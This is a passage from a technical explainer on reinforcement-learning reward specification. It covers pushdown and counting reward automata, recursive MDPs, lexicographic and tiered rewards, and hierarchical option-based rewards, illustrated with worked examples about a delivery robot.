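If the robot signals while a mark is on top, or makes a delivery when only # is left, the task ends without a reward.

These machines can reward any pattern of events that belongs to a deterministic context-free language, which is roughly one that a program can check in one pass with a single stack and no guessing. Examples include matching two counts and returning along the same route. A single stack can't match three counts, so these machines couldn't check that the robot collected all its samples, then ran exactly one test per sample, then delivered every sample.

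### How much of the stack the agent needs to know

A full policy chooses actions using the environment state, the machine state and the entire stack. A top-$k$ policy uses the same states but only the top $k$ stack symbols, so it fits in a finite table even if the stack can grow without bound. For the bin task, $k=1$ is enough. While delivering, the robot only needs to check whether the top symbol is • or #, because the machine does the counting.

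The same is true of a maze task in the paper, where the agent must find a treasure and return by the same route. The machine pushes each outward move onto the stack, and on the way back the right move is always the opposite of the top symbol. Up to ten outward moves can produce $(4^{11}-1)/3=1{,}398{,}101$ different stacks, but a top-1 policy distinguishes only five cases (four directions and an empty stack).

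Proposition 1 in the paper shows that the best policy that sees only the top $k$ stack symbols does as well as the best policy that sees the full stack if all situations with the same environment state, machine state and top $k$ symbols also have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal actions. Checking this condition requires solving the problem with the full stack first, which is practical only if the stack has a maximum size.

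The condition is stricter than necessary, because the situations only need to share at least one optimal action. In the maze, the agent can reach the same square by a short route or a long one, with the same last move. The best next move is the same in both cases, but with discounting the longer way back has a lower value, so the condition fails.

Sometimes the lower symbols matter. In a test called PaintWorld, the stack starts with one to five paint symbols, and the agent should request exactly that many units of soap. An agent that has access to only the top symbol can't tell whether the stack holds one paint symbol or five. The paper reports results for five agents, the first with access to the top symbol, the second to the top two, and so on up to five. Each additional symbol improved the result, and only the agent with access to all five was optimal.

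A smaller table is easier to learn, though. The top-1 agent learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares, while the full-stack agent learned it only in the 5 by 5 maze. The full-stack policy could in principle do at least as well, so its failures reflect slow learning rather than a limit on what it can represent.

All these tests limited episode length, so an enormous finite machine could have issued the same rewards. A delivery task comes closest to testing whether a stack helps with tasks of any length. Agents trained on four deliveries per episode then had to make eight. Those that learned with options and used only the top one or two symbols on the stack eventually made all eight consistently. Agents trained with ordinary Q-learning improved but did not reach the same level.

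### Counters and stored numbers

A counter can replace the stack in the bin task, since all the marks are the same. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed number of counters to a reward machine. Each transition can increase or decrease the counters by constant amounts, and it can depend on which counters are zero.

A machine with one counter is weaker than one with a stack, but a machine with two counters can simulate any computer program. Bester and colleagues use two counters for an office task in which the agent collects all the mail, makes one coffee per item and then delivers everything. Their automaton has three non-terminal states however much mail there is, while the equivalent finite machine needs more states as the maximum amount of mail increases. They claim their automata can model rewards in any formal language, which is slightly too strong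 because there are formal languages that no program can recognize.

Counters are awkward for tasks that depend on order. To record a route through the maze, a counting automaton has to encode it as a base-4 number in which each digit is a direction. In the maze experiments, one counting agent learned only the smallest maze and another learned none. The updates took exponentially many operations and episodes had a real-time limit, so the agents may have failed because the automaton took too long to run.

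A task can also need an unlimited count in theory but rarely in practice. In a version of a grid task from Bester and colleagues, the agent visits a square marked A until it changes to B, then has to visit C as many times as it visited A. In the pushdown experiments, the square changes with probability one half on each visit. The number of visits has no upper limit, but it exceeds 20 only about once in a million episodes, so a finite machine that counts to 20 would almost always give the right reward.

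Donnelly and colleagues write rewards in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which engineers use to check whether running software follows a specification. A specification can store values from events in variables and use them later. After each event, a monitor rewrites the specification into a description of what must still happen. This description is the monitor's state, and the agent receives it along with the environment state. RML can express everything an ordinary reward machine can, as well as counting tasks, but they do not establish its exact expressive power.

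In their main experiment, the agent reads a number $N$ from square A, then visits B, C and finally D, which it must visit $N$ times. They tested values of $N$ up to 10, with 20 runs for each. The RML agent learned the task for every value. Two agents with counting automata failed whenever $N$ was above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had defined no events for higher numbers in those automata. For $N$ up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than the counting agent that used ordinary Q-learning, but slower than the one that also learned from what would have happened in other automaton states.

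A finite machine could also express this task, because $N$ is at most 10. The experiment therefore shows that variables save the designer from listing every number in advance, but not that they add expressive power.

In another of their tasks, the agent must visit A some number of times, then B, and then C if it visited A fewer than a fixed $M$ times or D otherwise. RML can compare the number of visits with $M$ directly, so the specification doesn't grow with $M$. Donnelly and colleagues say that a counting automaton needs more branches as $M$ grows, because it can only test whether a counter is zero. But the automaton can avoid the extra branches by adding $M-1$ to its counter on the first visit and subtracting 1 on each later visit until the counter reaches zero. The counter is then zero exactly when the agent has visited A at least $M$ times, and the same few states work for every $M$.

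They also compared their system with RMLGym, an earlier system that uses RML to issue rewards but hides the monitor's state from the agent. Even with $N$ fixed at 1, the RMLGym agent did not learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes. The agent that received the monitor's state did learn it reliably, with or without extra rewards for progress.

### Recursion in the environment

*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2022) puts recursion in the decision process itself. A recursive MDP consists of several component MDPs that can call one another and themselves. Each component has entries, where a call begins, and exits, where it ends. One example of a recursive MDP is an ordinary environment combined with a context-free reward. Suppose a robot has to reach a target without ever draining its battery. Charging by one unit can be modeled as a call and using one unit as a return,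 so the height of the call stack is the battery level. No finite reward machine can express this task if the battery has no maximum capacity, although real batteries have one.

Learning is simplest when every component has a single exit. The value of a call is then a sum:

$$x(\text{call})=x(\text{entry})+x(\text{return}).$$

The agent always comes back to the same point, so it can maximize its reward inside the call separately from its reward afterwards, and the best policy doesn't depend on the stack.

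This equation assumes that rewards are not discounted at each step. With ordinary discounting, a slow call causes every later reward to be discounted more, so how quickly the agent should finish a call depends on the rewards from calls further down the stack. Hahn and colleagues represent this discounting by adding a second exit that leads straight to the end of the process.

When a component has several exits, the Recursive Q-learning algorithm replaces the stack with a list of numbers, one for each exit, giving the return the agent expects after leaving the current component by that exit. The agent should behave the same way under any two stacks that give the same list. The list has a fixed length, so it suits a neural network as input, but its entries can be any real numbers.

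In one experiment, the agent had to reach the centre of a three-by-three grid with a sequence of moves that reads the same backwards. A stack can check this only if something marks the middle, so Hahn and colleagues gave the agent a special action to mark it. Over ten runs, a neural-network version of Recursive Q-learning converged to an optimal strategy, while an ordinary deep Q-network failed to find a good one. The ordinary network treated calls and returns as normal transitions and had no list of exit values, so it lacked information as well as a suitable algorithm.

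### Learning with infinitely many states

An agent's state now combines the environment state, the machine state and the stack or counters. If there are finitely many combinations, ordinary Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration. Krug and Neider prove this for their finite machines. Bester and colleagues limit the length of episodes, which bounds the counters and gives their learning algorithm the same guarantee.

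Without a limit there are infinitely many combinations. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state, still converges to the optimal values if $\gamma<1$, because a pushdown machine has finitely many rules and therefore bounded rewards. But each round must update infinitely many states, so no computer can carry it out exactly. Donnelly and colleagues note that the standard guarantees for learning with tables no longer apply.

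Using only the top of the stack makes the table finite but doesn't restore the guarantee. When the robot delivers a sample and removes a mark, the new top symbol could be • or #, and the agent can't tell which from the old one. The process may therefore not be Markov for a top-1 agent.

Hahn and colleagues prove that Recursive Q-learning converges on recursive MDPs when every component has one exit, or when there are several exits but no randomness. They assume that every policy finishes in a finite expected time and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They do not prove convergence for random processes with several exits. The bin task already needs more than one exit, because a call can end correctly or incorrectly.

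They also show that no algorithm can decide, for every recursive MDP, whether some strategy has a value above a given threshold. The proof uses a machine that reads a word and accepts it with some probability. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine accepts some word with probability above one half. In the recursive MDP, the agent puts a word on the stack letter by letter, and as the calls return, they feed the letters to the machine. The process stops early with probability $q$ at each letter.

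As printed, the proof gives no reward for stopping early. Long words then almost never earn anything, which leaves only finitely many to check. Paying $\tfrac12$ for an early stop fixes this. A word of length $n$ that the machine accepts with probability $p$ then has the value

$$\tfrac12+(1-q)^n\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

which is above $\tfrac12$ exactly when $p$ is.

Hahn and colleagues prove that an agent can still learn the optimal value to any chosen accuracy, with high probability, if rewards are discounted or the stack tends to shrink in a suitable way. Discounting makes this possible because distant rewards add little to the return. If $\gamma=0.9$ and no reward exceeds 1 in size, everything after the first 66 steps changes the return by less than 0.01. A finite machine that issues the right rewards for 66 steps and nothing afterwards therefore gives every policy a value within 0.01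 of the right one. The machine still can't express the bin task for every number, because it can't rank two behaviours that differ only after step 66.

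## Rewards ranked by priority

Stacks and counters give a reward more memory. Ranking rewards by priority adds no memory and changes only how the designer compares policies.

Take the robot's list again, with the risk of injury to bystanders first and deliveries second. Formally, a lexicographic comparison of two lists of values $u$ and $v$ follows the rule

$$u>_{\text{lex}}v\iff u_k>v_k\ \text{ at the first position } k \text{ where } u_k\neq v_k.$$

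Each morning the robot picks one of three plans. If it stays idle, it injures nobody and delivers nothing. If it drives slowly, it injures nobody and delivers one crate. If it drives fast, it delivers ten crates on average but has a 1% chance of injuring someone. If the first value is the negative of the injury risk and the second is the average number of crates delivered, the plans have values $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.01,10)$. Driving slowly ranks first, staying idle second and driving fast last.

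### The axiom that strict priority breaks

A designer with these priorities violates only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, continuity. Continuity requires that if $B$ is ranked between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. Let $A$ be one delivery without injury, $B$ no delivery and no injury, and $C$ an injury. Mix $A$ with probability $\alpha$ and $C$ with probability $1-\alpha$. For every $\alpha$ below 1, the mixture carries some risk of injury, so it is worse than $B$. At $\alpha=1$ the mixture is just $A$, which is better than $B$, so no value of $\alpha$ makes the mixture and $B$ equally good.

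*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954. If a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, expected utility still represents it, but the utility of each outcome is a list of numbers. The designer compares the expected lists lexicographically.

Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough when one outcome is infinitely bad and the designer's preferences among the other, safe outcomes are continuous. Under their axiom, Safety First, any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The unsafe outcome has utility $(-1,0)$ and a safe outcome has $(0,u')$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility. The expected first entry is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, as in the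 robot's list.

### Lists of rewards over time

To get from outcomes to rewards, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness. If the same event comes before two possible futures, the designer either ranks the futures as she did without it or no longer cares which one follows. The second case covers events that end the task. For an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$, utility then has the form

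$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

This resembles a Bellman equation, except that $r(e)$ is a list of rewards and the matrix $\Gamma(e)$ replaces the discount factor. The matrix has zeros above its diagonal, so a lower-priority value can never affect a higher-priority one. If the designer's preferences also satisfy temporal $\gamma$-indifference with one fixed $\gamma$, the matrix reduces to that discount factor. A decision process with such rewards is a lexicographic MDP.

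The theorem as stated promises a finite list, but this needs a further assumption. Suppose a designer considers $n+1$ deliveries infinitely better than $n$, for every $n$. Her preference can satisfy all the axioms, yet it needs infinitely many ranks. The version with a single unsafe outcome avoids this problem. There, an event that neither ends the task nor causes an injury gives

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

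The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the future is safe. Suppose there is no discounting, and the robot delivers a crate worth 1, then has a 10% chance of injuring someone and otherwise delivers one more crate. The future after the first delivery has utility $(-0.1,0.9)$, and the whole sequence has utility $(-0.1,1.8)$. The first crate adds only 0.9 because the axioms make all runs with an injury equally bad, so an injury cancels the credit for earlier deliveries.

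### When a memoryless policy is optimal

In an ordinary finite MDP with $\gamma<1$, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for finite lexicographic MDPs in which every diagonal entry of $\Gamma$ is below 1. They start with the first reward and keep only the best actions for it in each state. Every policy that uses only these actions is optimal for the first reward, so the second reward defines an ordinary MDP on them, and the same step can be repeated for each later reward.

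Without the condition on $\Gamma$, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the robot's first priority is to reach the shelter eventually, for an undiscounted reward of 1. The second reward is 1 for each step it spends charging at the depot, with $\gamma=0.9$. Charging for $n$ steps and then leaving is worth $(1,\,10(1-0.9^n))$, so charging for one more step before leaving is always better. But a robot that charges forever never reaches the shelter and gets $(0,10)$, which is worse than leaving after any number of steps.

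The safety formula above also fails the condition, because the first diagonal entry of its matrix is 1. The conclusion still holds there if $\gamma(e)$ is always below 1. The robot loses first-priority value only when it injures someone, so it can't put off safety as it put off reaching the shelter, and always taking one of the safest actions keeps the risk at its minimum.

Constrained MDPs, which maximize one reward subject to limits on others, behave differently. If the designer allows a 0.5% risk of injury, the robot does best by driving fast on half its days and slowly on the rest, for an average of 5.5 deliveries. None of the three plans alone does as well within the limit, so the optimal policy must be random. In general, the best memoryless policy can also depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which priorities satisfy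 but constraints violate.

### One large weight

In any one finite MDP, a single reward $w\,r_1+r_2$ with a large enough $w$ can replace the list, provided that both rewards use the same discount factor. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero gap, $\delta$, between their first values. Let $D$ be the range of their second values. Compared with a policy that has a higher first value, a policy loses at least $w\delta$ on the first term and gains at most $D$ on the second. Any weight above $D/\delta$ therefore gives the same optimal policies as the list. For the robot, $\delta=0.01$ and $D=10$, so any weight above 1,000 works.

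The table lexicographically ranks the three plans and a policy that drives fast on a random 5% of days and slowly on the rest.

| Policy | Values | Score with $w=500$ | Score with $w=2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | $(0,\ 1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| idle | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| slow 95%, fast 5% | $(-0.0005,\ 1.45)$ | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| fast | $(-0.01,\ 10)$ | 5 | −10 |

A weight of 2,000 puts the three plans in the right order but ranks the random policy above staying idle. A larger weight corrects this comparison, but every weight gets some comparison wrong, because the robot could drive fast on an even smaller share of days.

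Skalse and Abate prove that if a flat reward reproduces an ordering of policies based on their values under several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. They conclude that no flat reward reproduces the lexicographic ordering over all policies, including stochastic ones, if at least two of the rewards rank policies in ways that are not trivial, identical, or exactly opposite. The same theorem rules out a flat reward for most cases of ranking policies by their lowest value across the rewards.

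A fixed weight can also select the wrong optimal policy in a new environment. In a building where fast driving carries a risk of only 0.1%, a weight of 2,000 gives fast driving a score of 8, and the robot drives fast. Preventing this requires a weight above 9,000, and a building with a lower risk requires an even higher weight. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The advantage of a priority list is that it ranks random policies correctly and works across environments.

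### The same gap in the learning algorithm

Choosing a weight this way requires knowing $\delta$, but learning directly from the list has the same difficulty. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapts Q-learning by keeping a separate table of action values for each reward. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose first value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then compares those on the second value, and so on. The agent needs the tolerance because its estimates for equally good actions are rarely exactly equal.

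Their proof of convergence requires the tolerance $\tau$ to be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, and they note that one generally can't know this limit in advance. (As printed, the condition also rules out exact ties, and without ties the lower rewards would never matter, so it presumably means the smallest non-zero gap.) With a larger $\tau$, the agent may give up some of the first value, but in the long run no more than $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.01 when $\tau=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

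Weighting gives a similar guarantee. An optimal policy for $w\,r_1+r_2$ gives up at most $D/w$ of the first value, because the second value could not make up for a larger loss. With $D=10$ and $w=1{,}000$, this bound is also 0.01.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a tolerance in planning with known transition probabilities. Its first objective is to minimize the largest single cost along the path, so the state must also record the largest cost so far. A task can therefore need memory in addition to ranked objectives.

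### Minimum values instead of a ranking

Miura uses several rewards differently, setting a minimum for each. A policy is acceptable if its value for every reward reaches that reward's minimum. Acceptable policies are not ranked against each other, so the agent has nothing left to maximize.

This rule can express the two-lane task, in which the robot should use the same lane in both directions. Let the first reward give 1 for taking the south lane from the depot and −1 for taking it from the shelter, and let the second reward be its negative. Set both minimums at −1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the policies have these values:

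| Policy | First value | Second value | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| (N,N) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (S,S) | 0.53 | −0.53 | yes |
| (S,N) | 5.26 | −5.26 | no |
| (N,S) | −4.74 | 4.74 | no |

A priority list of flat rewards can't express this task. For each reward on the list, the values of the two matching policies add up to the same total as the values of the two mismatched policies. If both matching policies ranked above the mismatched ones, adding their lists of values would give a lexicographically larger total, which contradicts the equality.

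Miura proves that minimums can capture every set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same discounted state-action counts as an unacceptable one. Those counts are the coordinates from his condition for a single reward. In these coordinates, a deterministic policy is a corner of the region that all policies occupy, so it can't be an average of other points. A flat reward with a minimum can therefore exclude any one unacceptable policy while admitting all the acceptable ones. Excluding them all may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, though the corridor needs only two. Miura does not give an algorithm for finding these rewards.

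The theorem doesn't extend to random policies. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip has values 0.26 and −0.26, so it passes both tests, even though it uses different lanes half the time. Its expected counts are the average of those for (N,N) and (S,S), and any set of minimums that admits two policies also admits their average.

### Tiered rewards

Zhou, Sowerby and Littman (2022), in *Specifying Behavior Preference with Tiered Reward Functions*, keep a single reward but choose its numbers to imitate priorities. In the simplest version, they sort states into obstacles, background and goals. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the task. The rewards must satisfy

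$$r_{\text{obs}}<\frac{r_{\text{back}}}{1-\gamma}<r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term, $b$, is the return from staying in the background forever. Reaching a goal at step $t$ returns $b+\gamma^t(r_{\text{goal}}-b)$, which is always above $b$ and falls with delay. Reaching an obstacle at step $t$ returns $b+\gamma^t(r_{\text{obs}}-b)$, which is always below $b$ and rises with delay. An agent therefore prefers any route to a goal over wandering forever, and prefers wandering forever to hitting an obstacle. This holds in every deterministic environment, so the same rewards work without any knowledge of the map.

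The guarantee is weaker when transitions are random. Zhou and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some time step one of these probabilities is strictly better. They prove that optimizing a tiered reward never produces a dominated policy. Ordering the rewards without the tiered inequality does not guarantee this. On a small textbook grid with a goal and lava, they sampled 1,000 rewards that satisfied only $r_{\text{lava}}<r_{\text{back}}<r_{\text{goal}}$, and 90.5% led to dominated policies.

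But a policy can be undominated and still take risks. Let $\gamma=0.9$, $r_{\text{back}}=-0.1$, $r_{\text{goal}}=1$ and $r_{\text{obs}}=-2$, so that $b=-1$. A short route ends at step 4, reaching the goal with probability 90% and hitting an obstacle otherwise. Its average return is about 0.12. A safe route reaches the goal at step 20 and returns −0.76. Neither route dominates the other, and the agent takes the short one. The designer can make it take the safe one by setting $r_{\text{obs}}$ below about −15.3, but that threshold depends on the two routes, just as the weight on injuries depended on the building.

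### A map of seventeen formalisms

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying a task. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of memoryless policies that the other can. These orderings cover all memoryless policies, including random ones, so adding ranked rewards together with a large weight on the higher priority fails to reproduce the full ordering.

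They prove that each of five formalisms can express a task that the other four cannot:

- reward machines;
- linear temporal logic, which scores a policy by the probability that a formula is true of the whole run;
- limit average reward, the long-run average reward per step;
- regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities;
- outer nonlinear Markov rewards, which apply a function to the expected return.

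A policy's long-run average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only in the first hundred steps. A temporal formula is either true or false of a run, so in a deterministic environment it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order. The score from a reward machine changes gradually as the policy changes, but the score from a temporal formula can jump. An example is the formula "never step in the water" on an endless run. If the robot has the same positive chance of stepping in at every moment, it will almost certainly do so eventually, so its score is 0 however small the chance is, and 1 only when the chance is exactly zero.

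Lexicographic orderings go beyond all five in that some of them match no real-valued score, even one that assigns an arbitrary number to each policy, as Subramani and colleagues show. The robot's three plans illustrate why. For every risk strictly between 0 and 1%, the robot can mix the plans to get that risk with a range of average deliveries. A single score would therefore have to give each level of risk its own interval of numbers, with no overlaps. Each interval would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of risk and only countably many fractions.

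No amount of memory helps with this, because a reward machine still gives each policy a single number as its value. However, a reward machine can express the two-lane task by rewarding the robot for repeating its last lane. A priority list on the original states can't, so neither kind of hierarchical reward can express everything the other can.

The more expressive formalisms are probably harder to optimize. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ones they compare is tractable in general, but they argue for this without proving it and leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work. These formalisms can also involve many reward functions. To show that an arbitrary function of several expected returns can express everything that a function of the policy's discounted transition counts can, they use one reward function for every combination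 of state, action and next state, which makes 400 for ten states and four actions.

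## Whether Markov and semi-Markov algorithms still work

Extra expressiveness is of little use if no algorithm can find a good policy for the reward. Qian and colleagues claim that subtask rewards avoid this difficulty, because a pair $(r_H,r_L)$ still fits standard decision processes and the algorithms that solve them. They support this with three propositions, one about carrying out an option and two about choosing one. (The propositions don't cover rewards with an unbounded stack, where the set of states becomes infinite, or ranked rewards, which need their own form of dynamic programming.)

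### Carrying out one option

For any fixed option $o$, the environment's states, actions and transition probabilities form an MDP with the low-level reward $r_L(\cdot,o,\cdot)$ (Proposition 1). This holds because the reward depends only on the state and the action when $o$ is fixed, and the other parts come unchanged from the environment. Each option therefore has its own MDP, and any MDP algorithm can be used on it. Qian and colleagues used PPO, which improves a neural-network policy in small steps.

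The option's stopping rule determines how long the MDP lasts. If the chance of stopping, $\beta_o(s')$, depends only on the state the robot has just reached, the Bellman equation is

$$Q_o(s,a)=r_L(s,o,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\max_{a'}Q_o(s',a').$$

A designer who instead cut off every option after 30 steps would have to add the elapsed time to the state, because the robot should act differently when little time is left.

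The factor $1-\beta_o(s')$ excludes all rewards after the option stops. Where the option leaves the robot therefore has no effect on the option's policy, unless $r_L$ itself rewards some final states more than others.

### Choosing the next option

Proposition 2 states that the choice of options is an SMDP whose states are the pairs $(o^-,s)$. An SMDP needs states, choices, an expected reward for each choice, and a joint distribution over the next state and the time it takes to get there. Only the distribution takes any work. Suppose option $o$ starts in $s_0$. The probability that it follows the path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_k$ and stops at the end is

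$$\beta_o(s_k)\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\Big(\sum_a\pi_L(a\mid s_i,o)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a)\Big)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\big(1-\beta_o(s_i)\big).$$

The first product is the chance of making these moves, and the second is the chance of not stopping early. Summing over all paths of length $k$ that end in the same state gives the distribution. For example, suppose the depot is three moves away, each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failed move leaves the robot in place. An option that stops at the depot then lasts three steps with probability 0.729 and four steps with probability about 0.219.

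The previous option $o^-$ doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects only the reward. An agent that learns a model of the environment therefore needs only one transition model per option, regardless of which option came before.

The formula contains $\pi_L$. The proof takes the low-level policies, the set of options and their stopping rules as given. It also requires every option to stop eventually, since otherwise the probabilities add up to less than 1. If the whole task has a deadline, the state must include the time left.

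With these conditions in place, the agent can use SMDP Q-learning. After running option $o$ for $k$ steps and arriving in $s'$, it makes the update

$$Q(o^-,s,o)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(o^-,s,o)+\alpha\Big[R+\gamma^k\max_{o'}Q(o,s',o')\Big],$$

where $R$ is the high-level reward for the run and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. On the right, $o$ has become the previous option.

Suppose the robot has just put down a leftover crate of food in the morning, and the depot holds one crate of each kind. It starts "deliver food" and gets the bonus of 0.5 for repeating the last kind. The delivery comes on the eighth step and adds $0.9^7\approx0.478$, so $R\approx0.978$ and $k=8$. Only medicine is then left to fetch. If the robot currently values that situation at 0.30, the quantity in brackets is $0.978+0.9^8\times0.30\approx1.107$. With an old estimate of 0.40 and $\alpha=0.5$, the new estimate is $0.5\times0.40+0.5\times1.107\approx0.75$.

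With more practice this estimate approaches 1.18, while the estimate for fetching medicine first approaches 0.68. After a delivery of medicine, the two values are swapped. An agent that left $o^-$ out of its table would mix the two cases. If it tried each combination equally often, its estimates for both options would end up at about 0.93, and it would have no reason to prefer either.

The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning tables also applies here, but not to the neural networks that Qian and colleagues used at both levels.

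### Choosing again at every step

Proposition 3 replaces $r_H$ with a single-step reward that depends on the previous step's option $o^-$, the current state $s$ and the option $o$ chosen now. The environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi_L(a\mid s,o)P(s'\mid s,a)$. Because the agent chooses an option at every step, the process is an ordinary MDP on the pairs $(o^-,s)$. This proof also takes the low-level policies as given.

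The stopping rule no longer appears in the transitions. Qian and colleagues put it into the policy instead:

$$\pi^{\text{step}}(o\mid o^-,s)=\beta_{o^-}(s)\,\pi_H(o\mid o^-,s)+\big(1-\beta_{o^-}(s)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[o=o^-].$$

The robot makes a real choice only when the previous option stops. Until then it must continue.

Without this restriction, some rewards would be easy to exploit. Suppose the depot never runs out, and the designer gives a reward of 0.5 whenever the new option differs from the last one, to make the robot alternate between food and medicine. Alternating as intended earns 0.978 per eight-step errand, for a discounted total of about 1.72. A robot that could switch at every step would collect at least $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$ without delivering anything. The maximum in the update must also exclude forbidden switches, or the values will be those of a robot that can make them.

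Rewarding repetition causes a different problem. In the middle of an errand, the previous option is also the current one, so a bonus for $o=o^-$ is given at every step after the first. An eight-step errand then earns about 2.35 in bonuses even if the robot has just switched from food to medicine. Repeating the last kind of errand still earns 0.5 more, but long errands become more attractive than short ones. In Rescue World, picking up and delivering are separate options, so a new errand always begins with a change of option, and a designer can distinguish starting an errand from continuing one.

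Qian and colleagues had a language model write single-step rewards, then summed them over each option in the two domains where they used an SMDP. They used the MDP form in the simulated kitchen because it worked better there with a deep Q-network. They also gave the kitchen agent demonstrations to start from, since rewards came late and the order of subtasks mattered a great deal.

### Training both levels at once

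If the low-level policies are still changing, the upper level's transition probabilities change with them, so its problem is non-stationary even if the environment does not change.

Suppose the robot can deliver a crate by road or through a tunnel. The road takes 12 steps. The tunnel takes 20 at first, because the robot gets lost, and 8 once it has learned the way. A delivery on the last step is worth $0.9^{11}\approx0.31$ by road. Through the tunnel it is worth $0.9^{19}\approx0.14$ at first and $0.9^7\approx0.48$ later. The upper level should therefore prefer the road early in training and the tunnel later. But if it stops choosing the tunnel too soon, the tunnel policy gets no more practice. An agent that learns from stored experience also has the problem that its memory is full of 20-step tunnel trips that no longer happen.

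Qian and colleagues avoid this by training the lower level first. They discard low-level policies that don't complete their subtasks well enough, then train the upper level on top of one that does. In the kitchen, the environment came with hard-coded low-level controllers. Proposition 2's assumption then holds exactly, but the lower level can't adjust to what the upper level needs.

Training the levels together can also work. Dietterich proves that his MAXQ learning algorithm converges even though every subtask learns at the same time. The proof starts with primitive actions, whose average rewards don't depend on anything else the agent learns. Once the subtasks below a given subtask have nearly settled, that subtask's transition probabilities have nearly settled too, and the remaining error shrinks to zero. The same argument then applies one level up.

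The theorem requires tables rather than neural networks, exploration that tries every action infinitely often while becoming greedy in the limit, and subtasks that break ties in a fixed order. If a robot stands equally far from two doors and its subtask is to leave the room, both doors are optimal for that subtask. But the doors lead to different places, so switching between them would keep changing the problem for the level above.

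### Two rewards without a common total

Even when both levels learn perfectly, they may be pulling in different directions. Suppose the robot can run a food errand by a slow route or a quick one, or run a medicine errand instead. The designer dislikes wet floors and penalizes them in $r_L$. The totals are:

| Errand | High-level total | Low-level total |
|---|---|---|
| food, slow route | 1.0 | −0.5 |
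| food, quick route | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| medicine | 0.8 | 0 |

The food policy maximizes $r_L$, so it takes the slow route. The upper level then compares 1.0 with 0.8 and chooses food. The result has neither the best high-level total nor the best low-level total. It doesn't maximize any weighted sum of them either, because with weight $w$ on the high-level total and 1 on the low-level total, the slow food errand beats medicine only if $w$ is above 2.5 and beats the quick food errand only if $w$ is below $\tfrac13$.

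Like any deterministic policy, this behaviour is optimal for some reward on a large enough state. But the designer didn't write that reward and might not recognize it as what she wanted.

The separation is sometimes deliberate. If a parent subtask counted its children's pseudo-rewards as real rewards, it would be solving a different task from the one the designer set. Dietterich prevents this by having each subtask learn two estimates of the reward that will follow its next choice, one with its pseudo-reward and one without. The subtask uses the first to choose actions, and its parent uses the second to evaluate the subtask. Qian and colleagues' designed low-level reward likewise never reaches the upper level, so if an errand always involves wet floors, the upper level gets no signal to avoid that errand unless $r_H$ also contains a penalty.

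The two levels can also use different discount factors. In the simulated household, Qian and colleagues used 1 at the lower level and 0.99 at the upper level.

The conflict is easier to manage if both levels derive their rewards from a single flat reward. Qian and colleagues note that the hierarchy can then be trained with existing algorithms such as option-critic, which learns the options and how to choose between them at the same time. But in this special case, the added expressiveness of hierarchical rewards is lost.

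### A room with two doors

Dietterich uses the example of a robot that has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next to show how optimizing subtasks separately can lower total reward. Suppose the near door is 3 steps from the robot and 8 from the goal, while the far door is 5 steps from the robot and 2 from the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The designer defines two subtasks: Exit, which ends at either door, and GoToGoal, which takes the robot from that door to the goal.

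With a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, the best policy for Exit is to use the near door. GoToGoal then takes the shortest available path, and the total reward for the trip is −11. This policy is recursively optimal because each subtask's policy maximizes its own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

A hierarchically optimal policy is the best policy the hierarchy permits. The hierarchy permits Exit to use the far door, so the hierarchically optimal trip costs 7.

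The hierarchy may not allow a globally optimal policy. Suppose the room also has a hatch, and the shortest route to the goal goes through it and takes 4 steps. If the designer left "open hatch" out of the actions available to Exit, no algorithm that learns within this hierarchy can find that route.

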